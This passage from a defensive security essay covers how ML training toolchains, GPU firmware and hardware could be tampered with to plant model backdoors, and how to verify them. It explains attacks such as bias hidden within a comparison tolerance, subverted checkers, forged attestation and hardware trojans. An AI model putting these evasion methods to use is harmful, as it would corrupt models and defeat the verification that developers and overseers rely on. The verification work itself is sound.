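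Running a finished model has a similar problem. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab (2025) asked a large Qwen model the same question 1,000 times with random word choice switched off and got 80 different answers. The main cause was that the server processes several users' requests together, and the size of the group affects the order in which numbers are added. They rewrote the relevant kernels, the small programs that run on the GPU, to use the same order for any group size, and all 1,000 answers were then identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the new kernels took 42 seconds instead of 26.

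With deterministic kernels, an engineer can repeat a calculation and compare hashes of the results without allowing for rounding differences. This would expose tampering that affected only one run, such as a malicious extension on one server. But a backdoor in a tool that both runs share, such as ptxas, would repeat exactly, much as an infected compiler reproduces itself when it compiles the compiler's source code, s, and the hashes would still match.

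### Comparing different GPUs and vendors

In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), Megha Srivastava, Simran Arora and Dan Boneh made training results match exactly across three types of NVIDIA GPU. Their method calculates in higher precision than the training needs and then rounds the results. When a number is close to the boundary between two rounded values, the first machine records which way it rounded, and the second rounds the same way. An attacker who tampered with the first machine could choose the direction in these close cases, though each choice would change a number only slightly.

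*Verde* (2025), from the company Gensyn, fixes the order of operations in software instead. If two runs disagree, a binary search through hashes of their saved weights finds the first step where they differ. With 100,000 steps, this takes about 17 comparisons, and only the disputed step needs a closer look. The main drawback is speed. The fastest matrix units on modern GPUs add numbers in undocumented ways that vary between generations and vendors, so software that needs identical results everywhere has to avoid them.

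Comparing an NVIDIA GPU with an AMD GPU gives better evidence than comparing two NVIDIA models, which share NVIDIA's assembler and libraries. The NVIDIA and AMD GPUs each use their own vendor's libraries, driver and firmware, so a backdoor in NVIDIA's cuBLAS library would not affect the AMD machine.

The two machines may still share the same PyTorch source code, Python interpreter and data loader, and Triton relies on LLVM for both vendors' GPUs. A backdoor in any of these could affect both results, just as a tampered copy of the strip utility can affect both sides of a compiler test. The engineer should list what the machines share and build those parts separately where possible. The CPU build of PyTorch from Guix is a slower option that shares less.

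### Setting a tolerance

When exact equality is impractical, the engineer has to decide how large a difference to accept. It is better to compare single training steps than finished weights, because small differences early in training can grow over thousands of steps. Both machines start from the same saved weights, batch and running averages that the optimizer uses to set the size of each update. If the model uses random numbers, those must match too. Each machine calculates one update, and the engineer measures the difference between the two as a percentage of the update's size.

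The tolerance should be a little larger than the differences that rounding alone produces. The engineer can estimate these differences by calculating some steps in 64-bit precision on a CPU and comparing both machines' results with those values. The estimate should not come only from past differences between the two machines, because if one was already tampered with, the tolerance would allow for the tampering. The engineer should also check each layer separately, because a large change to one small layer might barely affect the total for the whole model.

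An attacker can also hide changes within the tolerance. Suppose rounding alone causes differences of about 0.8 percent of an update, and the tolerance is 1 percent. An attacker adds a change of 0.5 percent to every step, always in the same direction. If the direction of the rounding errors is unrelated to that of the attacker's change, the combined difference is √(0.8² + 0.5²), or about 0.94 percent, so every step passes.

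Across 100,000 steps of equal size, the attacker's changes add up to 500 full updates. The rounding errors mostly cancel out, so they add up to about 2.5. Later training might undo some of the attacker's work, but 500 updates could be enough to plant a backdoor.

The engineer can look for a steady bias by averaging the differences over many steps. Over 1,000 steps, random errors of 0.8 percent shrink to about 0.025 percent, while the attacker's 0.5 percent bias remains. Averaging is less reliable in practice, because real rounding errors are not perfectly random and a careful attacker would vary the direction of the bias. But it takes almost no extra computation once the engineer has re-run the steps.

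No tolerance can catch an attack like DcL-BD, which a normal rounding difference activates. Passing a comparison also provides little evidence about untested inputs. *DiFR* (Karvonen et al., 2025) compared a model's output with that of a trusted copy using the same random numbers, and reliably detected a change to 4-bit weights within 300 tokens. But 4-bit weights affect the whole output, while a backdoor like ImpNet changes nothing until somebody uses the trigger.

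### How many steps to re-run

Re-running every step on a second set of tools roughly doubles the work, so a company may prefer to check a random sample. If it re-runs a fraction f of the steps and an attacker has altered k of them, the chance that the sample includes at least one altered step is about

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If tampering affects 10 of 100,000 steps, re-running 1,000 random steps checks 1 percent of them and has about a 10 percent chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰) of including an altered one. Re-running 30,000 raises that chance to about 97 percent (1 − 0.7¹⁰).

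These are the chances of detection only if the engineer recognizes every altered step they re-run. If some changes are small enough to pass the tolerance, f in the formula has to be multiplied by the share of altered steps the engineer would recognize.

| Steps re-run out of 100,000 | 10 altered, all recognizable | 10 altered, half recognizable | 200 altered, all recognizable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 5% | 87% |
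| 10,000 | 65% | 40% | Over 99.9% |
| 30,000 | 97% | 80% | Over 99.9% |

If none of the changes exceed the tolerance, the chance of detection is zero however many steps the company re-runs.

An attacker who alters only ten steps, far fewer than AiSPY needs, probably has to make each change larger. The company can check every step for unusually large updates without re-running anything, although a tampered machine could report false measurements.

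The attacker also must not know in advance which steps the company will check. As with AiSPY, the company should choose the steps only after they have run, using random numbers from another machine.

Re-running steps cannot detect a change made between them. An attacker could wait until step 500 has finished, alter the weights in memory, and let step 501 begin from the altered version. Both steps would pass when re-run. To catch this, a separate machine should confirm that the weights at the end of each step have the same hash as those at the start of the next. It should also compare the final trained weights with the file the company releases.

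The simplest solution for the company in the example is to repeat its whole fine-tuning job on a rented AMD server, checking each of the 2,000 steps from the saved weights. A laboratory training a frontier model would need nearly a third of its original computation to reach the 97 percent in the table, and would reach it only if it could recognize every altered step.

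## Checking the firmware of GPUs and servers

Repeating a job on an AMD server tests NVIDIA's firmware only indirectly. Checking the firmware directly is harder, because outsiders have no source code to rebuild and a program that queries a chip about its firmware usually gets the answer from that same firmware. Recent NVIDIA GPUs support device attestation, in which the GPU hashes its firmware during loading and sends out the hashes in a signed report.

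### What firmware a GPU server runs

A GPU server contains many small processors, most of which run their own firmware. The table lists the parts that matter most to a training run.

| Firmware | Normal job | What it could read or change if malicious |
|---|---|---|
| GPU system processor | Manages the GPU's memory and other resources | Weights, training data and results in GPU memory |
| GPU security processors | Check other firmware, hold keys, sign reports | All of the above, and the GPU's reports about itself |
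| Video BIOS | Sets up the GPU when it powers on | Settings that later firmware relies on |
| CPU microcode | Defines how the main processor carries out some instructions | Any program on the server |
| Boot firmware | Starts the operating system | The operating system, before its protections load |
| Management controller | Restarts, reinstalls and updates the server remotely | The boot firmware and operating system |
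| Network cards and GPU switches | Move data between GPUs and servers | Weights and gradients in transit |

Checks should also cover disk controllers, whose firmware the Equation Group's implants infected. Changing a model through firmware takes more work than changing it through PyTorch, because firmware handles the model as unlabelled numbers in memory. The attacker would have to recognize which numbers are the weights, or wait for one particular model.

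### How an H100 starts up

NVIDIA publishes only an outline of how the protections in its H100 GPU work. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) pieced together the rest by recording the traffic between NVIDIA's partly open driver and the GPU, then comparing it with patents, a conference talk and a forum post by an NVIDIA engineer.

The H100 uses secure boot, in which each piece of firmware checks the signature on the next before letting it run:

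1. On boards that have one, a separate controller called the external root of trust checks the firmware of the GPU's Foundation Security Processor (FSP).
2. Permanent code inside the FSP checks the same firmware again, and the FSP starts.
3. The NVIDIA driver puts two files in ordinary memory, a small loader and the main firmware for the GPU System Processor (GSP). It tells the FSP where to find the loader, and supplies the loader's hash, signature and public key.
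4. The FSP copies the loader, verifies its signature and lets it run.
5. The loader copies the main firmware into GPU memory, verifies it and starts the GSP.
6. The GSP starts SEC2, a security processor that decrypts and verifies data sent to the GPU.

The copying in steps 4 and 5 matters because an attacker who controls the server could otherwise change a file after the check. The FSP also has to compare the public key with something the driver can't alter, or an attacker could supply a malicious loader and a matching key.

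The evidence for the last step is weaker. It comes from the engineer's forum post, and Gu and colleagues couldn't observe the step because it happens inside the chip. The order also varies between generations. The driver code suggests that SEC2 can start the GSP on Blackwell, the generation after the H100's.

An attacker might load an old version of the firmware with a known flaw, because its signature is still valid. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes the usual remedy, rollback protection, in which the device refuses any firmware with a version number lower than the one stored in its secure memory.

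### How the GPU proves what it loaded

NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into each GPU during manufacturing. The GPU combines this key with hashes of its firmware to derive an attestation key, which it uses to sign its reports. Different firmware would therefore produce a different attestation key.

Five certificates connect the attestation key to NVIDIA. Each is a signed statement about who holds a key:

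- The root certificate belongs to NVIDIA and signs itself.
- The model certificate covers the type of GPU.
- The provisioner certificate covers the authority that issues identities to individual GPUs.
- The device identity certificate covers the key burned into this GPU.
- The attestation certificate covers the key that signs the report.

The GPU supplies the last two certificates in the chain, and the driver supplies the others. A tampered driver could supply a false root certificate, so the verifier, the program that checks the chain, uses its own copy of the root. It then checks the signatures and queries an NVIDIA service to find out whether any certificate has been revoked.

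Next the verifier requests the report, which contains 64 records. Each holds a hash of one measured component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. The report also includes the driver and video BIOS versions. The verifier downloads NVIDIA's signed list of acceptable hashes for those versions and compares the records with it. If any record doesn't match, the verifier concludes that the GPU is not in the expected state.

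A successful check proves that a genuine NVIDIA GPU loaded firmware that NVIDIA approved. This protects well against a dishonest cloud employee or a previous tenant who replaced the firmware. Red Hat (2026) says the purpose is to make sure the device's owner has not tampered with it.

The check does not test what the approved firmware does. If an attacker inside NVIDIA added a backdoor before the company signed a release, NVIDIA's list would include the backdoored file's hash, and every customer's check would succeed.

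This limit also applies to other security claims. *PAL*M* (2026), for example, describes a way to prove properties of large generative models, but its threat model assumes that the H100's hardware is trustworthy.

### Closed components and exposed registers

Most of the parts that implement these protections are closed. Gu and colleagues could not determine which processor produces the attestation report, because NVIDIA named the FSP in a talk but SEC2 in its patents. They consider the discrepancy harmless because both processors are inside the trusted part of the chip.

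The researchers also examined the H100 GPU's registers, which are small storage locations through which software controls the chip. The H100's confidential mode is supposed to hide most of them from the server's owner. The researchers read all 4.2 million positions in the relevant address range. In normal mode, 7.94 percent returned a nonzero value. In confidential mode, 99.78 percent returned zero, but 1,042 positions still returned other values.

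NVIDIA has not documented what most of these registers do. They may hold nothing more sensitive than a temperature reading. The test only read them, so it doesn't show that an attacker could change anything through them. Gu and colleagues reasonably ask NVIDIA to explain what each register does and why it has to stay visible.

Their tests of the link between the processor and the GPU produced more direct evidence of a weakness. The driver encrypts its commands to the GSP but leaves the markers for the next command unencrypted. By changing these markers, a malicious server owner might be able to repeat, skip or reorder commands. The researchers reported the weakness to NVIDIA and did not use it to alter a model. They couldn't determine how well the GPU protects CUDA's own transfers, which include weights and training data, because that software is closed-source.

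### Stolen keys and compelled vendors

Secure boot depends on NVIDIA keeping its signing keys secret. In 2022 the hacking group Lapsus$ broke into NVIDIA, and TweakTown's *NVIDIA hackers threaten to leak data* reported threats to release confidential files. The group leaked two of NVIDIA's certificates for signing Windows drivers. Both had expired, but Windows still accepted some drivers signed with them, and criminals soon used them to sign malware. There is no public evidence that the group obtained the keys for GPU firmware.

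Thieves who stole data from the computer maker MSI in 2023 published keys for signing firmware and keys for Intel Boot Guard, which checks a computer's boot firmware. Boot Guard compares the key with a value burned permanently into the hardware, so MSI could not fix the problem by issuing new keys for machines it had already sold.

Attestation gives some protection if a thief has stolen only NVIDIA's firmware-signing key. The GPU would run the thief's firmware, but the firmware's hash would be missing from NVIDIA's list, so the verifier would report a mismatch. This works as long as the code that computes the hash hasn't been compromised and the thief can't also sign a new list.

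Checking that NVIDIA signed a GPU's firmware gives no protection if a government compels NVIDIA to approve a backdoor, or secretly controls the people who sign the firmware. In an earlier case involving cipher machines, the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned the Swiss manufacturer Crypto AG and rigged machines that it sold to governments around the world. Customers could not have detected the rigging by confirming that their machine was a genuine Crypto AG product.

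Remote control of GPUs is technically plausible. Petrie and Aarne describe firmware that would stop an AI chip from working unless the manufacturer or a regulator renewed its authorization. They propose such controls openly as a way to enforce agreements about AI, and they want outsiders to be able to audit the design for backdoors. But a vendor could add a similar control to closed firmware without telling anyone.

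### The dispute over the H20

On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20. NVIDIA had designed the H20 for China as a less powerful relative of the H100, to comply with American export rules. The regulator pointed to calls in the US Congress for location tracking in exported chips, and said American AI experts had described NVIDIA's tracking and remote-shutdown technology as mature.

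NVIDIA denied that its chips contained backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. Its chief security officer, David Reber, followed on August 5 with a post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* He argued that a built-in kill switch would be a permanent flaw that hackers could exploit, and said NVIDIA opposed such features no matter who asked for them. A few days later, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster repeated the accusation.

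Neither side published technical evidence that an outsider could check. The regulator's argument shows that some American politicians wanted such controls and that the controls were feasible, but not that the H20 had them. NVIDIA had equally strong commercial reasons to keep backdoors out of its products and to deny any that existed. I'd guess the denial was true, mainly because discovery of a backdoor would have cost NVIDIA so much.

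Attestation couldn't have resolved the Chinese regulator's doubts, because they were about NVIDIA itself. A suspicious buyer would have needed the firmware's source code, a way to rebuild it, and some assurance about the chip that runs it.

### Flaws in signature checking

An attacker doesn't need a stolen key if the signature check is faulty. In February 2025, Google disclosed that AMD processors used an insecure hash to check microcode, according to a timeline of such flaws on the blog Unmitigated Risk.

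An AMD microcode update included a public key, which the processor hashed to confirm that it was AMD's. The hash function was secure only if its internal key stayed secret, but the processors shared one internal key, and it was an example from a published standard. Google's researchers could therefore create a signing key with the same hash as AMD's. In a demonstration, their microcode made the processor's random-number instruction always return 4.

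The attack required administrator access to the server, but a cloud provider has that access. AMD released a fix, and tenants with protected virtual machines on AMD servers can use attestation to confirm that it is installed.

NVIDIA's older GPUs have had problems too. OSNews described two hobbyist tools that bypass the signature check on the video BIOS of cards up to the RTX 20 series. In September 2026, *FACEB13D exploit* (Krohn, 2026) showed how to remove the limits that firmware places on a cryptocurrency-mining version of the A100, the H100's predecessor. Part of the firmware used weak encryption with a guessable test key. Decrypting the code revealed a memory bug in a program that NVIDIA had signed.

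Both cases are evidence that people with enough time and cheap hardware can find flaws in firmware even when its maker tried to keep it unreadable, but neither shows that the H100 has the same weakness.

Petrie and Aarne explain that an attacker with physical access can also briefly disturb a chip's voltage while it checks a signature. This can make an unprotected chip accept firmware it should reject.

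### Physical attacks on confidential computing

Confidential computing is meant to let a tenant use a rented server without trusting the provider. The processor encrypts the memory of the tenant's virtual machine with keys that the provider's software can't reach. Confidential mode extends this protection to the GPU. The tenant checks two reports, one from the processor about the virtual machine and one from the GPU about its firmware.

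In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) defeated this arrangement. They placed a small circuit board between a memory module and its slot to record the encrypted data passing through. Their equipment cost less than $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the price of such a setup at about $170,000.

Intel's memory encryption always turns the same data at the same address into the same encrypted text. When Intel's software signs a report, it looks up values in a table, and the secret key determines which ones. Researchers recognized these values by their encrypted form and worked out an Intel attestation key from a single signature. With that key, they could sign a report falsely certifying any virtual machine as protected.

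This also made the GPU's report worthless, although nobody had broken NVIDIA's keys. A GPU report shows that a genuine GPU somewhere is in the right state. The tenant relies on the protected virtual machine to confirm that this GPU is doing the work. Chuang and colleagues forged the processor's report, attached a real GPU report from a different computer, and ran programs without any protection while passing both checks.

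Intel (2025) responded that its technology is still not meant to prevent such physical attacks, and AMD takes the same position about its processors. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel indicated that it can't fix the encryption in existing processors with an update.

*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post, estimates that a physical attack takes 15 minutes. A stranger would struggle to get near a server in a large provider's data center, but a bribed technician could easily find the time, and a state that can compel the provider wouldn't need to hide the attack. Confidential computing is therefore reasonable protection against remote attackers up to OC3 or OC4, but weak against an OC5 attacker who can reach the building.

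### Weak management controllers

Management controllers are an easier target than GPU firmware because administrators reach them over a network. In March 2025 the security company Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in MegaRAC, AMI's management software, which many server makers use. An attacker could log in without a password and then reinstall the server or replace its firmware. In June the US cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed that attackers were exploiting the flaw.

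A flaw in Supermicro's controllers let malicious firmware pass a hash check. Each firmware update contained a list of the regions that the controller should hash before accepting the update. The security company Binarly showed in 2025 that an attacker could add a different list pointing to an untouched copy of the original code. The controller would hash the copy, find that it matched Supermicro's signature, and install the malicious code stored elsewhere in the file. Supermicro had already fixed an earlier version of this flaw, but Binarly found a way around the fix.

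Confidential computing limits the damage a compromised management controller can do. Gu and colleagues note that its threat model includes an attacker who already controls the management controller and may try to replace the GPU's firmware. Such an attacker could still shut the server down, and the controller remains a serious danger to jobs that don't use confidential mode, which are the majority.

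### GPUs that don't verify their firmware

Some GPUs accept any firmware. *MOLE* (Lu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examines Arm's Mali GPUs. Google (2025) estimates that about 45 percent of Android devices use the Mali driver. A small controller inside the GPU schedules its work, and the operating system loads the controller's firmware from an ordinary file.

Lu and colleagues altered the firmware of a phone's GPU to write a test value into memory, and the GPU ran the altered firmware without checking a signature. The firmware could also write to memory that the phone's security features were supposed to protect. Malicious firmware could wait until the GPU decrypted a protected task, then read the data directly. The researchers add that the firmware is closed-source and passes through several companies, some of which post it on GitHub.

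Hasan (2025) reports in *FAARM* that the attack can copy out more than 40 megabytes of data a second and change an AI model's results. Hasan proposes a defense, also called FAARM, that uses the processor's most privileged software to verify the firmware's signature, reject old versions and lock the memory that holds the firmware. The check took 1.34 milliseconds on average, but Hasan measured this in a software emulation, not on a real Mali GPU. The result supports the design but doesn't show that it is ready to deploy.

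Nobody trains large models on Mali GPUs, but the attack shows that if an H100 didn't check firmware signatures, anyone who controlled the operating system could install firmware that changes a model's answers.

### Hardware trojans

Even if the firmware is perfect, the chip it runs on could contain a hardware trojan, an extra circuit that stays inactive until a chosen condition occurs. Childress and colleagues point out that analyzing a model's software cannot reveal one.

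The most relevant experiment is in *Evil from Within* (2023), by Alexander Warnecke, Julian Speith and colleagues. They added a trojan to the design of a commercial AI accelerator from Xilinx, which runs on a reprogrammable chip. When the accelerator ran a particular traffic-sign recognition model, the trojan replaced 30 of the model's weights (0.069 percent) as they passed through. The altered model then misclassified signs that carried the attacker's trigger. The stored model never changed, so its hash would still have matched. The trojan enlarged the circuit by 0.24 percent and did not slow it down.

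In an earlier experiment, Joseph Clements and Yingjie Lao (2018) altered the circuits for an average of 0.03 percent of the neurons in one layer of a small network. The changes made the network misread a chosen handwritten digit, and testing with ordinary data did not reveal them.

Both experiments used small image models, and the attackers knew the model in advance. A trojan designed into a GPU would have to recognize a model that might not exist for years, unless the trojan was configurable, as Warnecke and colleagues' was. Inserting it would also require help from someone at the chip's designer or manufacturer, so hardly anyone except OC5 attackers could do it. Comparing training steps on GPUs from different vendors might expose a trojan that is active during training, but not one that stays inactive until triggered.

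### Public incidents up to December 2026

No attacker is publicly known to have used GPU firmware to alter a model outside a laboratory. The 2026 incidents and demonstrations that came closest involved memory, drivers or monitoring software.

*GPUBreach* (2026) used Rowhammer, a technique in which a program reads parts of memory so rapidly that nearby bits flip. The researchers flipped a bit in the table that controls access to GPU memory, and could then tamper with models, steal cryptographic keys and take over the server. They demonstrated the whole attack on only one GPU. Error-correcting memory is a common defense against bit flips, but The Hacker News reported in August that another attack had overcome it on a workstation card (*New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000*, 2026). Attestation would not reveal either attack, because the GPU hashes the firmware when it loads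 and these attacks don't change it.

*High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (Markovic, 2026) reported in October that hundreds of GPU servers had exposed a vulnerable NVIDIA monitoring program to the internet. Attackers could crash the program, which would be a nuisance but would not let them change a model.

The breach of South Korea's National AI Data Center, which serves about 200 institutions and companies, was more serious. *Hackers Breach South Korea's National AI Data Center* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the intruder first tried to get in on November 29 through a flaw in an NVIDIA driver. The attack spread to the hypervisors, the software that runs customers' virtual machines. *NHN Cloud Nvidia GPU Driver Breach* (KBY Technologies, 2026) notes that the operator, NHN Cloud, had not said which driver was involved when it disclosed the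 breach on December 6. NHN Cloud had not reported any altered models or firmware.

This record is only mildly reassuring, because few people outside NVIDIA can examine its GPU firmware. On the other hand, the Korean intruder reached the hypervisors through a driver, which suggests that most attackers don't need to compromise firmware.

### A procedure for the server's owner

An owner can handle the hardware, and should use that advantage:

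1. Record the serial number, firmware versions and device identity certificate of every GPU on delivery. Do this again after repairs, because a replacement part may come from a different source.
2. Put management controllers on a separate network that only a few administrators can reach. Install the latest firmware and change the default passwords.
3. On a random sample of servers, read the chips that store the boot firmware and the controller's firmware with an external reader. Compare the code with the maker's official files, leaving out areas that hold settings. This avoids asking possibly malicious firmware to report on itself.
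4. Start each GPU in confidential mode and verify its report from a separate, clean machine. Send a fresh random number with each request, so that the GPU can't replay an old report.
5. Keep a copy of NVIDIA's reference values. If NVIDIA later changes the accepted hash for an old version without explanation, ask why.
6. Test a few GPUs to confirm that they reject altered firmware, as the draft SL5 standard requires.
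7. Repeat a sample of training steps on another vendor's GPUs. This is the only step that tests what NVIDIA's approved firmware actually does.

Any company that owns its servers can afford the first five steps, which are sensible against OC3 and OC4 attackers. The last two are mostly for laboratories that expect OC5 attackers.

### A procedure for a cloud tenant

A tenant can't open the server, so it depends more heavily on the two attestation reports:

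1. Rent a confidential virtual machine with a GPU in confidential mode. Jobs that mainly calculate run at close to normal speed, according to *The Serialized Bridge* (2026), but jobs that move a lot of data to and from the GPU slow down.
2. Verify the processor's report on a computer outside the cloud. It should match the hash of the virtual machine image that the tenant built, and show current microcode.
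3. Have the verifier inside that image check the GPU's report. As *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains, the two reports have to be checked together.
4. Release the keys to the weights and training data only after both checks succeed.
5. Ask the provider for signed evidence that the machine is in its own data center. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) notes that NVIDIA's attestation does not show where a GPU is. Rezabek (2026) describes evidence of this kind from Google, which signs a certificate for a virtual machine's security module.
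6. For a job on several GPUs, rent a whole server if possible. On shared Blackwell B300 servers, *The Serialized Bridge* found that tenants can't yet verify the software that controls the connections between GPUs.

If a report doesn't match the reference values, the most likely cause is that the verifier doesn't yet have values for that firmware version. The tenant should download the current values from NVIDIA and try again on a different server, without sending any data to the first one. If the provider suggests turning off the check to get the job running, the tenant should rent from another provider.

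## What a passed check is worth when the attacker may control the checker

A cloud tenant who checks both attestation reports relies on a compiled verifier program. Computing hashes, comparing builds and checking proofs also rely on compiled programs. An attacker who can tamper with a training toolchain may be able to tamper with these programs too, and a tampered checker will report a pass even when the check should fail.

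### The case that checking is futile

Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself", and that no amount of checking source code would change this. A line beneath the title of the printed lecture suggested that trusting the people who wrote a program might matter more than trusting a statement that the program was clean. On this view, a check only moves trust from whoever built the tool to whoever built the checker, and somebody must eventually decide to trust a person.

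Karger and Schell took a similar view of testing in their 2002 retrospective, calling it "utterly useless" against malicious software that waits for a key the testers don't know. They had protected one of their own Multics trap doors with such a key. They added that when a penetration team finds nothing, this shows only that this particular team failed to find anything. They were nearly as critical of intrusion detection systems. They had rehearsed their attack on an Air Force machine before trying it at MIT, so a monitor at MIT could have detected only one odd event before they erased the evidence.

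For several years afterwards, people occasionally asked Karger and Schell whether a leftover trap door had caused unexplained crashes of the MIT machine. The two men had left none. Although any user of the machine could read the Multics source code, asking Karger and Schell was still the surest way to find out.

Machine learning widens the problem. Ross Anderson, one of the ImpNet researchers, concluded that a trustworthy model needs assured origins for the model, the compiler, the training data, the order of the batches, "in short, everything" (reprinted in *Inserting a Backdoor into a Machine-Learning System*, Schneier on Security, 2022). Anyone who uses closed GPU software cannot literally meet that requirement. Inspecting the finished model can't replace those assurances either. The online essay *Reflections on Trusting Trust & AI* points out that a skilled reverse engineer could find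 Thompson's backdoor in the compiler's machine instructions, but nobody can yet fully work out what a large network's weights do.

No check can establish its own trustworthiness. The argument that checking is therefore futile depends on a weak assumption, that an attacker who controls one tool also controls whichever tool the defender uses next.

### What the attacker has to foresee

Wheeler thinks it is pointless to complain about having to trust others, since people also depend on others for food. He thinks Thompson's attack was a problem because nobody had a practical way to verify a compiler independently. Diverse double-compiling provides one. To defeat it, an attacker would have to subvert every compiler the tester might later choose.

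In *Countering "Trusting Trust"*, a 2006 post on his blog Schneier on Security, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier argued that someone testing one compiler with another needs one uncompromised compiler but doesn't have to know which one it is. He was answering the objection that such a test just creates a new compiler to trust. A reader added that no compiler can recognize programs in languages not yet invented, so a defender could always write a new one.

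Independent checks are a serious obstacle for an implant like Thompson's, which recognized the compiler by three exact lines of text. To defeat them, the implant would have to recognize any program that computes hashes, compares files or lists machine instructions, including programs written after the attack. A language model could probably do that, but a capable one would add hundreds of megabytes to the compiler, and consulting one over the internet would fail on an isolated machine.

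An attacker who works beneath the checker has a much easier task. Malicious disk firmware that returns a clean file to any program computing a hash doesn't need to identify the program. Another of Schneier's readers described an operating system that patches even a clean compiler in memory each time it starts. A third suggested a build script that makes two copies of a program, offers the clean one for testing and installs the other. So the defender should run the check on a different machine, with a different operating system, and test the installed file.

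People have also doubted whether independent compilers are easy to find. In a comment on the news site LWN, *Diverse Double-Compiling (DDC) counters "trusting trust"*, Wheeler (2013) answered that most compilers have different authors and that a worried tester can write another. That answer was more convincing before Intel rebuilt its compiler on LLVM. Ten years later Jeremiah Orians, who wrote the M2-Planet compiler in Guix's bootstrap, objected that double-compiling contributes nothing without proof that one compiler is clean or that the two share no compromise. Wheeler (2023), in *Blog post about a talk by Ken Thompson*, replied that double-compiling and reproducible builds help each other. Orians set the standard too high by asking for proof, because a second compiler that is probably independent still makes tampering less likely to escape detection.

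Karger and Schell also still favored checking, but they wanted to shrink the part of a system that needs it. Their 1974 report took up an Air Force panel's idea of a "reference monitor", which would control every access to data, resist tampering and be small enough for someone to prove correct. By 2002 they could cite two working systems built around such a core, one of which ran on ordinary x86 processors. Guix applies the same principle with its 357-byte seed.

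But a small, correct core does not protect a system from the programs it admits. Spinellis (2003) gives the example of Microsoft's Xbox, which was designed to run only certified games. Every certificate was valid, but hackers altered the saved data of one carelessly written game so that loading the data let them start Linux. Similarly, a GPU with perfect firmware and a valid report would still train a model on a server where PyTorch had loaded a malicious file.

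### What a pass does to the odds

The more likely a tampered tool is to pass a check, the less a pass is worth. The numbers here are illustrative because nobody knows the real ones.

Suppose attackers have tampered with 100 of 10,000 tools, or 1 percent. An honest checker catches 90 of the 100 and passes every clean tool. That leaves 9,910 tools that passed, 10 of which are bad. A tool that passes therefore has about a 0.1 percent chance of having been tampered with, down from 1 percent before the check.

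Now suppose that in 80 of the 100 tampered cases the attacker also controls the checker. Those 80 all pass. The checker is honest in the other 20 cases and misses 2 of them, so 82 bad tools pass along with 9,900 clean ones. A pass now lowers the chance only to about 0.82 percent. In general, if *c* is the chance that the attacker controls the checker and *d* is the share of tampering that an honest checker catches, a tampered tool passes with probability

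c + (1 − c)(1 − d)

A second checker with the same risk of being controlled by an attacker, independent of the first, passes 82 percent of the 82 remaining bad tools, or about 67. The chance that a tool that passes is bad then falls to about 0.67 percent. If an attacker who controls one checker always controls the other, the second can help only in the 20 cases where both are honest, so about 80 bad tools still pass and the chance is about 0.80 percent.

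| Checks that the tool has passed | Chance that a tampered tool passes | Chance of tampering after the pass |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 1% |
| One honest checker | 10% | 0.10% |
| One checker, attacker controls it in 80% of tampered cases | 82% | 0.82% |
| Two such checkers, controlled independently | 67% | 0.67% |
| Two such checkers, controlled together | 80% | 0.80% |
| Ten such checkers, controlled independently | 14% | 0.14% |
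| Ten such checkers, controlled together | 80% | 0.80% |

Ten checkers are hardly better than one if compromising one compromises them all. If each were compromised independently, it would take twelve to match a single checker known to be honest. Making the check more thorough doesn't help much either. If honest checkers caught all tampering instead of 90 percent of it, one pass would still leave a 0.80 percent chance of tampering. Even with the 90 percent catch rate, moving the check somewhere the attacker has only a 20 percent chance of controlling would lower the chance of tampering after one pass to 0.28 percent, which is better than six independent checkers at the original risk of attacker control.

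Real checkers usually fall somewhere between fully independent and all controlled by the same attacker. An attacker skilled enough to control one is more likely than average to control another, and two checkers may share an operating system, a download site or an administrator's password. Users of LiteLLM in October 2026 could have confirmed that the package matched its published hash, that the upload was authorized and that the signatures on the Docker images were valid. All these checks depended on one release pipeline, so an attacker who controlled it could make them all pass.

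The calculation also assumes that clean tools never fail the check, although tcc and GCC both did at first in Wheeler's tests. A failure is still worth explaining, because an attacker who controlled the checker would have no reason to let a tool fail.

### Which attackers a pass rules out

Some attackers are more likely than others to control the checker, so a single figure for all of them leaves out a difference that matters. Thieves rarely bother to subvert a defender's hash program, but a state service with months inside a network might. Suppose that thieves tampered with 90 of the 100 bad tools and never control the checker, and that states tampered with the other 10 and always do. The check catches 81 of the thieves' tools and none of the states'. That leaves 19 bad tools among the 9,919 that pass, so a pass lowers the chance of tampering to about 0.19 percent.

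One ordinary check cuts the risk fivefold, but the states' share of it rises from a tenth to more than half. Repeating the same kind of check could lower the total risk to about 0.10 percent at best, because the states' 10 tools would pass every time.

The best practical argument for defending against easy attacks first is that almost all the known attacks on machine-learning software have been grade 1, and an attacker who can steal an upload key in an afternoon has little reason to spend a year on a self-reproducing implant. The record is biased, though, because it contains only the attacks that somebody found.

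Karger and Schell considered this question in 2002, when organizations were trusting weaker systems than Multics in more dangerous environments. They saw four possible explanations: the systems were safer than Karger and Schell claimed, the attackers were less capable or motivated, the information was worth less, or people could not or would not recognize that they needed something better. The second and third may well apply to a company fine-tuning an open model, but they don't apply to a laboratory whose weights and research a foreign intelligence service wants. If states were responsible for half the tampering such a laboratory faced, the same check would lower a 1 percent risk only to about 0.55 percent.

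### AI models as authors and reviewers

These estimates treat the authors of a tool and its reviewers as different people. In the leading laboratories, AI models increasingly do both jobs.

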